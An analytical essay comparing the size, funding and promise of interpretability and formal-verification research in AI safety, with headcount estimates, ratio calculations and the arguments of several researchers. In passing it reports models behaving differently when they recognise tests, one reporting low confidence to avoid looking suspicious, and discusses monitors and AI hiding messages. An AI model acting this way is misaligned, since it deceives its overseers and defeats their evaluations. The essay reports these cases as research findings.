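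A multiplier has a surprising effect on the $1/R$ rule. If all $R$ people in a field do $m$ times as much work as they would without AI, the field's effective size is $mR$. A newcomer with the same tools adds $m$, so the proportional increase is

$$\frac{m}{mR} = \frac{1}{R},$$

exactly as before. A newcomer without the tools adds only $1/(mR)$. In a field of 100 people with $m = 1.9$, the equipped newcomer adds 1% and the unequipped one about 0.5%. AI labour therefore weakens the case for joining a field mostly for people who will have worse tools than those already there, such as a student on a small grant who would be competing with a frontier lab.

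### Why $600,000 can't simply be added for each person

The $2,400 figure covers OpenAI's whole research organisation. The company's earlier post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) uses "researcher" for everyone in that organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Interpretability is a small part of the organisation, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its interpretability staff use more AI than their colleagues or less.

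Both the use and the usefulness of agents vary between kinds of work. According to OpenAI, median use rose 56-fold in research and 27-fold in engineering between November 2025 and June 2026. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. An interpretability team that runs many similar experiments might get a lot from agents, while one trying to work out what counts as a good explanation might get little.

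Estimating a budget also requires the mean rather than the median. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The top tenth therefore added at least $700 to the mean, and the next four-tenths, who used at least $600 each, added at least another $240. The mean was thus at least $940, even if everyone else used nothing. By autumn, the heaviest users were using up to $23,000 a day, so the October mean was probably well above $2,400.

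The figure also goes out of date quickly. Median use rose fourfold between mid-August and October, and Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, had found the same pace in earlier data. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which median daily use was near zero in February and about $150 in June. Interpolating between these points gives only about $100,000 for the median researcher from January to October, so $600,000 is a yearly rate based on October's use, not the amount spent over the actual year. The doubling can't last long, because another twelve months of it would take the median to almost $10 million a day.

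Mink, who writes for The Rundown AI, points out that OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own use. Its true cost might be a fraction of $600,000. But a university group that buys the same service pays list price and gets the same work from each token. Valuing everyone's use at one price therefore makes sense for comparing effort, as long as readers don't mistake the result for a lab's actual spending.

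A rough test is to assume that the roughly 75 interpretability staff at the three frontier labs all use as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher did in October. That would add about $44 million to interpretability's $87 million and raise the money ratio from 2.6 to 3.9. At the median researcher's August level of use, it would add only $11 million. Goodfire and ARIA's teams need no addition, because Goodfire's $50 million to $75 million a year and the ARIA grants already have to cover their AI use.

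Counting AI labour could raise or lower the ratio of interpretability to verification researchers, which is 5.7 by headcount. About one in six interpretability researchers works at a lab or Goodfire and probably has generous access to AI. But AI agents are especially useful for writing proofs, because a checker catches their mistakes, and Ammann expects agents to be the heaviest users of the language her programme is designing. If the top multiplier of 2.8 applies to every verification researcher but only to the company staff in interpretability, the ratio falls to 2.6. If it applies only to the company staff, the ratio rises to 7.4.

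### Computing power

A headcount also leaves out computing power, which interpretability can use in large amounts. A model with 60 layers of 7,000 activations each produces 420,000 numbers for every word or word fragment it reads. At two bytes per number, storing the activations for a billion fragments takes 840 terabytes, before any analysis. In February 2026, Goodfire published work on collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, which few university groups could afford to do. Proof checkers mostly run on ordinary processors, so verification needs computing power mainly for the AI that writes the proofs.

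The best way to count computing power is to multiply the hours used by the hourly rental price and add the result to the money total, unless the budget already includes that cost. Also converting the computing power into extra people would count it twice.

Companies can move computing power between projects much faster than they can move staff. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. The following week, the computing power going to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for those models fell by 59%. Other models received about 85% of the computing power Astra lost. A lab worried about a new model could presumably give its interpretability team a large share of its computing power just as quickly, so one week's allocation is a poor guide to the year's. An outsider would need the computing hours used over the whole year.

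### Carrying a range through a division

Dividing the lowest interpretability headcount by the highest verification one, then the highest by the lowest, gives

$$\frac{465}{200} \approx 2.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1{,}180}{85} \approx 14.$$

Both ends assume that one field's count is as wrong as it can be in one direction and the other's is as wrong as it can be in the opposite direction. That is unlikely if the errors are independent. In that case, let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the factors by which the top of each range exceeds its geometric midpoint. The factor $f$ for the ratio comes from

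$$\ln f = \sqrt{(\ln f_1)^2 + (\ln f_2)^2}.$$

Here $f_1$ is 1.59 and $f_2$ is 1.53, so $f$ is 1.88 and the range narrows to between 3.0 and 10.7.

We can reasonably treat the errors in these two headcounts as independent, because the interpretability figure comes from Arb Research's guesses and the verification figure comes mostly from ARIA's budgets. That assumption is less reasonable when one team guessed both numbers, but shared errors can cancel out in the ratio. For example, a team that overestimates both fields by 50% still gets the right ratio.

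### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time while holding the rest at their midpoints shows where better data would help. The first four rows of the table start from the headcount ratio of 5.7, and the other rows start from the money ratio of 2.6.

| Input | Values tried | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of verification | All safety-motivated proof work, or guaranteed safe AI only | 5.7–19 |
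| Interpretability headcount | 465–1,180 | 3.6–9.1 |
| Verification headcount | 85–200 | 3.7–8.7 |
| Repeats in the interpretability count | Half or none | 2.8–5.7 |
| Lab spending on interpretability staff | $25–110 million | 1.8–4.3 |
| Share of Goodfire counted | 20–100% | 2.0–3.4 |
| AI use by lab staff | None, or October's rate | 2.6–3.9 |
| Spending by other verification groups | $3–16 million | 2.0–2.9 |
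| Timing of ARIA's spending | Late or even | 2.2–2.9 |
| Years Goodfire's round lasts | Three or two | 2.4–2.8 |
| Exchange rate | $1.34 or $1.25 | 2.6–2.7 |

The choice of boundary affects the estimate most, and more data cannot remove that effect. The headcounts and the labs' unpublished budgets have the next largest effects. The number of years Goodfire's money will last barely matters, and one staff number from Anthropic would improve the estimate more than perfect knowledge of Goodfire's spending plans.

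The last table combines all the measures. Its ranges use the lowest and highest values of every input except the share of Goodfire, which is fixed at half.

| Measure | Interpretability ÷ verification | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| People, with guaranteed safe AI as verification (late 2025) | 4–93 | 19 |
| People, narrow interpretability and guaranteed safe AI (late 2025) | 1.6–33 | 7 |
| People, middle boundary | 2.3–14 | 5.7 |
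| People, adjusted for AI tools | 1.1–18 | 5.7 |
| People, priced by employer | 3.1–29 | 9.5 |
| Identified spending per year | 1.1–5.9 | 2.6 |
| Identified grants per year | 0.1–0.2 | 0.14 |

The adjustment for AI tools uses multipliers up to 2.8, and its middle value assumes that both fields have equal access to the tools. The grants row compares interpretability grants with ARIA's programme alone.

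More people work on interpretability than on formal verification under every reasonable choice at the narrow and middle boundaries. Even if half of the interpretability count were duplicates, the lowest middle-boundary ratio would be 1.2. The order would probably reverse only at the wide boundary. Once both fields have matching boundaries and ARIA's teams are counted, the middle values are all below 10, so very large ratios, such as the 122 to 1 implied by McAleese's table, don't hold up.

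Interpretability probably gets more money too, though this is less certain. If we use the low estimate for the labs, count only a fifth of the Goodfire figure and use the high estimate for verification, verification gets slightly more, at $48 million a year to $38 million. Verification's lead in grants is even less certain. Coefficient Giving alone may give about $1 billion in 2026, and if 2.3% of that went to interpretability, it would match ARIA's average annual spending.

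## Judging whether each field is still neglected

A count becomes a verdict only when we add a comparison group and an estimate of $k$, which stands for how promising a field is. Suppose AI safety has $R$ people in total and field $i$ has $R_i$ of them. Under logarithmic returns, total progress is $\sum_i k_i \ln R_i$. It is highest when one more person would do equally well in every field, so $k_i/R_i$ is the same everywhere and each field's share of the people equals its share of the promise:

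$$\frac{R_i}{R} = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}.$$

A field is crowded, relative to the rest of AI safety, if it has a larger share of the people than of the promise. Interpretability has 20% of technical safety staff by McAleese's count. A newcomer does 44% as much good there as elsewhere if interpretability offers 10% of the promise, and 1.7 times as much if it offers 30%.

### Why interpretability attracts so many people

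The best-known claim that interpretability is crowded comes from Neel Nanda's July 2025 interview. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that anyone trying to allocate people efficiently should expect mechanistic interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". The phrase "probably too popular" comes from Wiblin's written summary.

His reasons are mostly about how people choose a field. He called mechanistic interpretability a "nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so absorbing that people work on it whether or not it is the best use of their time. It is also easy to start, because beginners can follow free tutorials and run experiments on free computing resources. Newer areas have less teaching material. These include AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and work on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately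 train to misbehave.

Interpretability researchers are also better at publicity. Nanda's example was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations because researchers had amplified one of its internal features. Many people were excited about it, but few asked him whether a written instruction could have had the same effect.

If Nanda is right, interpretability would attract more than its share of people even if it were only as valuable as other safety research. This is a better argument than the headcount alone because it gives a reason to expect too many people in interpretability rather than too few, though it doesn't show how large the excess is. Nanda was also comparing interpretability with other alignment research, such as scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check), which he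 thought got too little attention. He wasn't comparing it with formal verification or with AI research as a whole.

### Why a crowded field can still need people

Nanda thought a much larger share of AI researchers should work on safety, including interpretability. He had lost confidence in fully reverse-engineering models but gained confidence in more modest projects, moving from a low chance of "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance of "a medium big deal". So he doubted that joining the field was worth much less than a few years earlier. There were also more obvious things to do, such as taking an open model that behaves badly and finding out why.

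He also thought that people who worry about neglectedness overestimate how easily researchers can switch fields. He likes quick feedback from experiments and expected to be much less effective elsewhere. Such differences in productivity can outweigh crowding. If interpretability has 20% of the people and 10% of the promise, someone who is 2.3 times as productive there does just as much good in interpretability as elsewhere. He advised people with no strong preference to choose a more neglected field. One of his former trainees, Cody Rushing, now works on AI control.

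"Oversubscribed" may describe the applicants better than the staff. Nanda pointed out that there are limits to how fast teams can grow and how many people experienced researchers can supervise. He had supervised about 50 junior researchers himself, equal to a quarter of the couple of hundred people he thought were in the field. An experienced supervisor would shorten the queue for supervision that another beginner would lengthen. The $1/R$ rule gives both the same value, so it isn't much help to a senior researcher deciding whether to move into interpretability.

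### The case for more investment

Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) compared interpretability with AI as a whole, where a constant stream of new models gets far more attention. Silva and Oduro's figures imply that interpretability made up only about 2% of papers at ten AI conferences in 2025. Amodei asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field and said it needed many more academics and independent researchers. This doesn't contradict Nanda, who was comparing interpretability with other safety research.

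Amodei's main argument was that interpretability might not be ready before very powerful AI arrives. He would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI", a scan that finds a wide range of problems in a model, within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

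As a rough calculation, suppose the field had 200 people in mid-2025, grew by 25% a year and needed seven and a half years to finish the job, which would take about 3,900 person-years in total. Doubling the staff at the start would have brought the finish forward by 2.3 years. Finishing by the end of 2027 would have required almost 1,200 people at the start, six times the assumed 200. By that standard, a few hundred people were far too few. The calculation assumes that the job is a fixed amount of work that people can do in parallel, and it leaves out AI labour.

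AI labour matters a lot for some interpretability work. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one of its models, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Someone who checked 100 a day, 250 days a year, would need 40,000 years to get through a billion. Anthropic uses AI to label features. The size of the task is therefore a better reason to add computing power and improve tools than to add people.

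Amodei has an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic was hiring interpretability researchers, investing in interpretability start-ups and planning to use the technology to win customers. Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, has an interest too, but he was more willing to concede points. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) answered the objection that neural networks are too complex to explain. Potts argued that because people built these systems and can observe them completely, they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to explain. He also listed cases where interpretability had improved models. For example, the discovery of "induction heads", components that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen, led to better versions of another type of network.

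Potts wrote, though, that he had no success story for interpretability in safety. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, OpenAI noticed from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on behavioural tests in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment, because he expects those tests to fail eventually. He wanted more people to join the field but also wanted it to "diversify away from AI safety", so some of the new researchers would not be working on safety.

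### The case that the field has too much money

The opposite view is that interpretability doesn't work and so gets too much support. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers want to explain a model with terabytes of parameters in text short enough for a person to grasp, perhaps a kilobyte. An explanation that short would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. If it didn't, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far simpler.

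The essay then reviews the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. The essay calls the returns "roughly nonexistent" and recommends scaling down the resources.

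This is a claim that $k$ is low, and it has two weaknesses. First, it may be possible to explain one behaviour briefly even if a whole model can't be. Second, the essay recommends one kind of interpretability, representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns of activity spread across many neurons. This method falls inside the middle boundary for interpretability. The essay's author also uses it, so the disagreement is partly about how to divide the same funding between branches of interpretability.

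"Roughly nonexistent" was also too strong even in May 2025. Anthropic had already trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and Nanda said that a team with a sparse autoencoder won by a wide margin. A more practical example, close to the success story Potts was missing, came later that year, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team suppressed the model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a direction from its activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

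### DeepMind's change of direction

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda (2025) presented the decision in a talk dated 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable proxy task, and tries the simplest methods first. In the leading example, the Sonnet 4.5 case, the best method was a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better.

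The team worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. It expected them to produce detectors that would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly didn't. It still considers them good for discovering things nobody thought to look for. It stopped prioritizing them because they didn't seem useful enough to justify "the field's levels of investment", a judgement as much about how crowded the area is as about the tool.

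Google DeepMind describes ambitious reverse engineering as "one bet among several" and doesn't want everyone to stop, but it thinks an additional researcher is more likely to have an impact by working on practical tasks. Nanda had similarly said in July that he thought the share of people trying to reverse-engineer models fully was too high, though it shouldn't be zero.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the new approach, arguing that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every task, only work that scores well will survive, and nobody will learn how the models function. Nanda's team partly allows for this by including tasks about understanding, such as finding a hidden goal, and by allowing short periods of open-ended exploration. But the team usually limits these periods to two weeks, and a question might take years to answer, so there is a good case for someone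 else, perhaps in a university, to keep working on the ambitious version.

### Crowded and uncrowded branches

Arb Research's ranges allow the same comparison between branches of interpretability. The third column below shows how much one more person would add to each branch, based on the geometric midpoint of its range.

| Branch | FTEs, late 2025 | One more person adds | Evidence about its promise |
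|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 0.7% | Nanda's team moved away from it |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 1.4% | Good for discovery, disappointing as a detector |
| Monitoring concepts | 50–100 | 1.4% | Probes are cheap enough for everyday use |
| Activation engineering | 20–100 | 2.2% | Exposed hidden misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 2.4% | Nanda's team moved towards it |
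| Model diffing | 10–30 | 5.8% | Some success in explaining what further training changed |

About 210 people work on reverse engineering and sparse coding, the two branches that Nanda's team found disappointing, compared with about 40 on pragmatic interpretability. So the argument that interpretability is crowded applies mainly to those two branches and is weaker for monitoring. Nanda called probes nearly ready for use against people who want help making biological weapons. Probes could also cut the cost of monitoring about a hundredfold if a company ran them on everything and used a more expensive monitor on only the most suspicious 1%.

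A small branch isn't automatically a better choice. If someone splits a field of 200 people into ten equal branches, each has a tenth of the people and a tenth of the promise, so $k/R$ doesn't change. Model diffing, the comparison of a model before and after further training, is a good choice only if it has more than its share of the important problems. Guaranteed safe AI, with a midpoint of 32 people, is almost twice the size of model diffing, but comparing it with all of interpretability hides that difference.

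Advice about where the next researcher should work also goes out of date. If pragmatic interpretability is as promising as reverse engineering and sparse coding combined, its advantage disappears once about 85 people have moved to it from those two areas. A well-known team can cause a shift of that size by announcing its own decision to move.

New techniques can also make a branch less crowded, by giving researchers new easy problems to work on. A 2026 survey of interpretability tools on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes several that hardly existed in 2024. One is the activation verbaliser, a second AI that researchers train to describe a model's activations in plain English. When Anthropic's Mythos model came across the answers to a test, a verbaliser's output indicated that Mythos had decided to report low confidence because high confidence would "look suspicious". But a verbaliser guesses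 when it can't interpret the activations, and nobody can check how it reached its description.

The survey concludes that current tools are "enough to help around the edges" but that nobody should rely on them. When OpenAI's GPT-6 seemed likely to make models' written reasoning less informative, some people suggested using interpretability instead, and experts replied that it wasn't good enough yet. With 2027 about to begin, Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most problems looks hard to meet. Amodei could take that as proof that the field needed more people, and AI Frontiers as proof that more people wouldn't have helped. The failures of sparse autoencoders as detectors support AI Frontiers' view of that line of research, but the results with probes and steering support Amodei's view of other interpretability work.

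### The argument for provable safety

Formal verification is clearly smaller than interpretability at the narrow and middle boundaries, but people dispute whether it should be bigger. Its supporters begin by pointing to the limits of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to provide the kind of quantitative evidence that society expects for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

In a 2023 paper, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the stronger claim that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable advanced AI. Omohundro defended this claim in a comment on Nora Ammann's 2025 post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a complex system with no proof of safety probably has flaws and that a powerful AI will find them. He therefore wants a gatekeeper that lets an AI's solution through only if the AI also submits a valid proof.

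Omohundro's argument is mostly about importance. If only proofs work against very capable AI, the scale factor in $k$ is very large. But a necessary method can still be impossible, so tractability needs a separate argument.

### The objections and the replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software testing tool, and spent much of his PhD on related problems. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he wants formal methods to be part of AI safety but thinks their supporters claim too much. Even a small language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for existing tools to verify.

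Supporters mostly accept this. Omohundro doesn't expect proofs about large language models to be practical, and Ammann replies that guaranteed safe AI doesn't attempt them. Its proofs concern what the AI's output would do according to a world model, which can be much smaller than the language model. Hatfield-Dodds had already argued that this only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

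Andrew Dickson, another critic, illustrates the gap with the Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed it on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software problems account for only about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions accurately enough, or show that the actual machine matches the one the proof describes.

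Ammann's main reply is that an incomplete model can still be safe to rely on if it is sound, meaning that everything it implies is true. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers could add a monitor that compares the model with events and switches to a simpler backup system when they differ. To identify the machine, she proposes cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware.

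Dickson also objected that supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that this misreads Dalrymple and colleagues, whose specifications can set a limit on the probability of harm. This answers the objection about certainty but not the one about world models.

Screening synthetic DNA is an example of the trade-offs involved in soundness. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating a human body, but in 2022 researchers could simulate only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists don't know what about 40% of human RNA does. Ammann suggests an easier question, which is whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. This test would be stricter than necessary and would reject some useful drugs and gene therapies. Omohundro proposes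 a still simpler approach, in which a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the proof would cover only the claim that the machine can't make anything else.

Each step makes the problem easier to solve but the result less valuable. Engineers could probably build Omohundro's machine without advances in biology, but it would be useless for sequences that nobody has approved yet. Ammann's version would handle new sequences, though she admits it is beyond current abilities.

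The same trade-off appears with human psychology, since a capable AI might manipulate the people who read its answers. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that each answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or refuse, which leaves it no room to hide a message. One commenter asked how much economically valuable work would meet that condition. Writing an email or planning a marketing campaign would not.

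Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for areas with well-established science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Another commenter, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, complained that supporters talk about closed, well-understood areas when arguing that the method is feasible, but about powerful AI in general when arguing that it matters. If that is fair, they are making the same mistake as someone who counts only a narrow field's staff but credits them with a broad field's benefits. He added that he had been offered co-authorship of the original paper but didn't believe its core claims, and he called the agenda "vaporware".

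Someone replied in the same discussion that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA's projects would test it. By December 2026, that test hadn't really happened, because ARIA had cancelled the part of its programme meant to build a general-purpose workflow for guaranteed safe AI. ARIA said at the time that it still believed in the programme's vision. Its 2026 thesis gives two reasons for the cancellation, faster AI progress and worse prospects for international agreement. These don't show that the mathematics would have failed, but poor prospects for adoption do lower $k$.

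The largest demonstrations since then, such as Anthropic and Theorem's AI-written proofs, concern ordinary software, where Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson already thought verification was useful. Astral Codex Ten concluded in 2026 that alignment researchers were not on track to produce proofs about the behaviour of AI systems themselves. The critics have so far been right about the narrow version of the field, and Ammann has been right that AI would make proofs much easier.

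### Is a small field a bad sign?

Formal verification may have few people because well-informed researchers looked at it and rejected it. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this possibility could matter. Suppose someone thinks that verification's $k$ is equally likely to be 100 or 10, for an average of 55. They also think the field would have a 30% chance of still being small if it were promising ($k = 100$), because few safety researchers have the skills, and a 90% chance if it weren't. Seeing that the field is small then lowers the chance that it is promising from 50% to 25%, and the average $k$ from 55 to 32.5. This reduces the expected value of joining by a factor of 1.7, much less than the 5.7-fold advantage that verification has from the headcounts at the middle boundary.

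The right penalty depends on why people stayed away. Hatfield-Dodds's rejection was clearly informed, since he knew the tools and attended the workshop where the paper was drafted. But the paper's 17 authors include the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and verification specialists such as Clark Barrett. Signing a position paper takes much less commitment than working on the problem, so this is weaker evidence than 17 people changing jobs would be. The response to ARIA's first call suggests that many other specialists had never been offered money to consider AI safety, a reason for low numbers that is unrelated to the field's promise.

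Anyone who has already weighed Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's arguments has little or no reason to lower $k$ further because few researchers work in the field. Other researchers stayed away partly because of the same arguments, so lowering $k$ for both the arguments and the headcount would count the arguments twice.

### The break-even point

How much less promising would verification have to be to cancel the advantage of its size? By the $1/R$ rule, one more person does equally well in both fields when

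$$\frac{k_V}{k_I} = \frac{R_V}{R_I},$$

where $V$ stands for verification and $I$ for interpretability. At the middle boundary, the central estimates are 130 people in verification and 740 in interpretability. With interpretability's $k$ set at 100, the results are as follows.

| Verification's $k$ | Good done by one more person in verification, compared with interpretability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 times |
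| 50 | 2.8 times |
| 18 | The same |
| 10 | 0.6 times |
| 1 | 0.06 times |

Verification is the better choice if it is at least 18% as promising as interpretability. If the errors in the two headcounts are independent, this break-even point lies between 9% and 33%. It also depends on how we measure each field's size and how quickly returns diminish.

| Measure of size | Interpretability ÷ verification | Break-even $k$, logarithmic returns | Break-even $k$, square-root returns |
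|---|---|---|---|
| People, narrow boundary | 7 | 14 | 38 |
| People, middle boundary | 5.7 | 18 | 42 |
| Identified spending | 2.6 | 38 | 62 |

The square-root column deserves some weight because both fields are young. In the least favourable case, verification must be almost two-thirds as promising as interpretability, so its small size gives it little advantage.

To illustrate the 18% figure, suppose solving either problem would do equal good. If doubling the effort on interpretability had a 10% chance of solving it, which is Kwa's baseline, doubling the effort on verification would need only a 1.8% chance to be as worthwhile. Someone who shares Hatfield-Dodds's view of world models might well put the chance below 1.8% for guaranteed safe AI in the open world, but 1.8% seems low for electricity grids.

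But the two problems probably don't matter equally, because guaranteed safe AI leaves out chatbots and much else. If it addresses half as much of the risk from AI as interpretability does and is half as tractable, its $k$ is 25, above the break-even point of 18. If it addresses only a quarter as much of the risk and is still half as tractable, its $k$ is 12.5, below break-even. Informed people disagree by more than that, so the headcounts don't settle which field to choose. They do rule out some combinations of views. For example, someone who thinks verification is a third as promising as interpretability, and accepts the middle headcounts and logarithmic returns, should expect a typical newcomer to do more good in verification.

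Verified software needs a separate estimate. There is now little doubt that it is tractable, so its $k$ depends on how much of AI's danger comes through insecure software. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader said that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda". Another replied that AI companies can't keep a powerful model under control if a hostile state can steal it. If the second reader is right, the work is valuable, and a newcomer could add the most by deciding what to prove about the computers that store the model.
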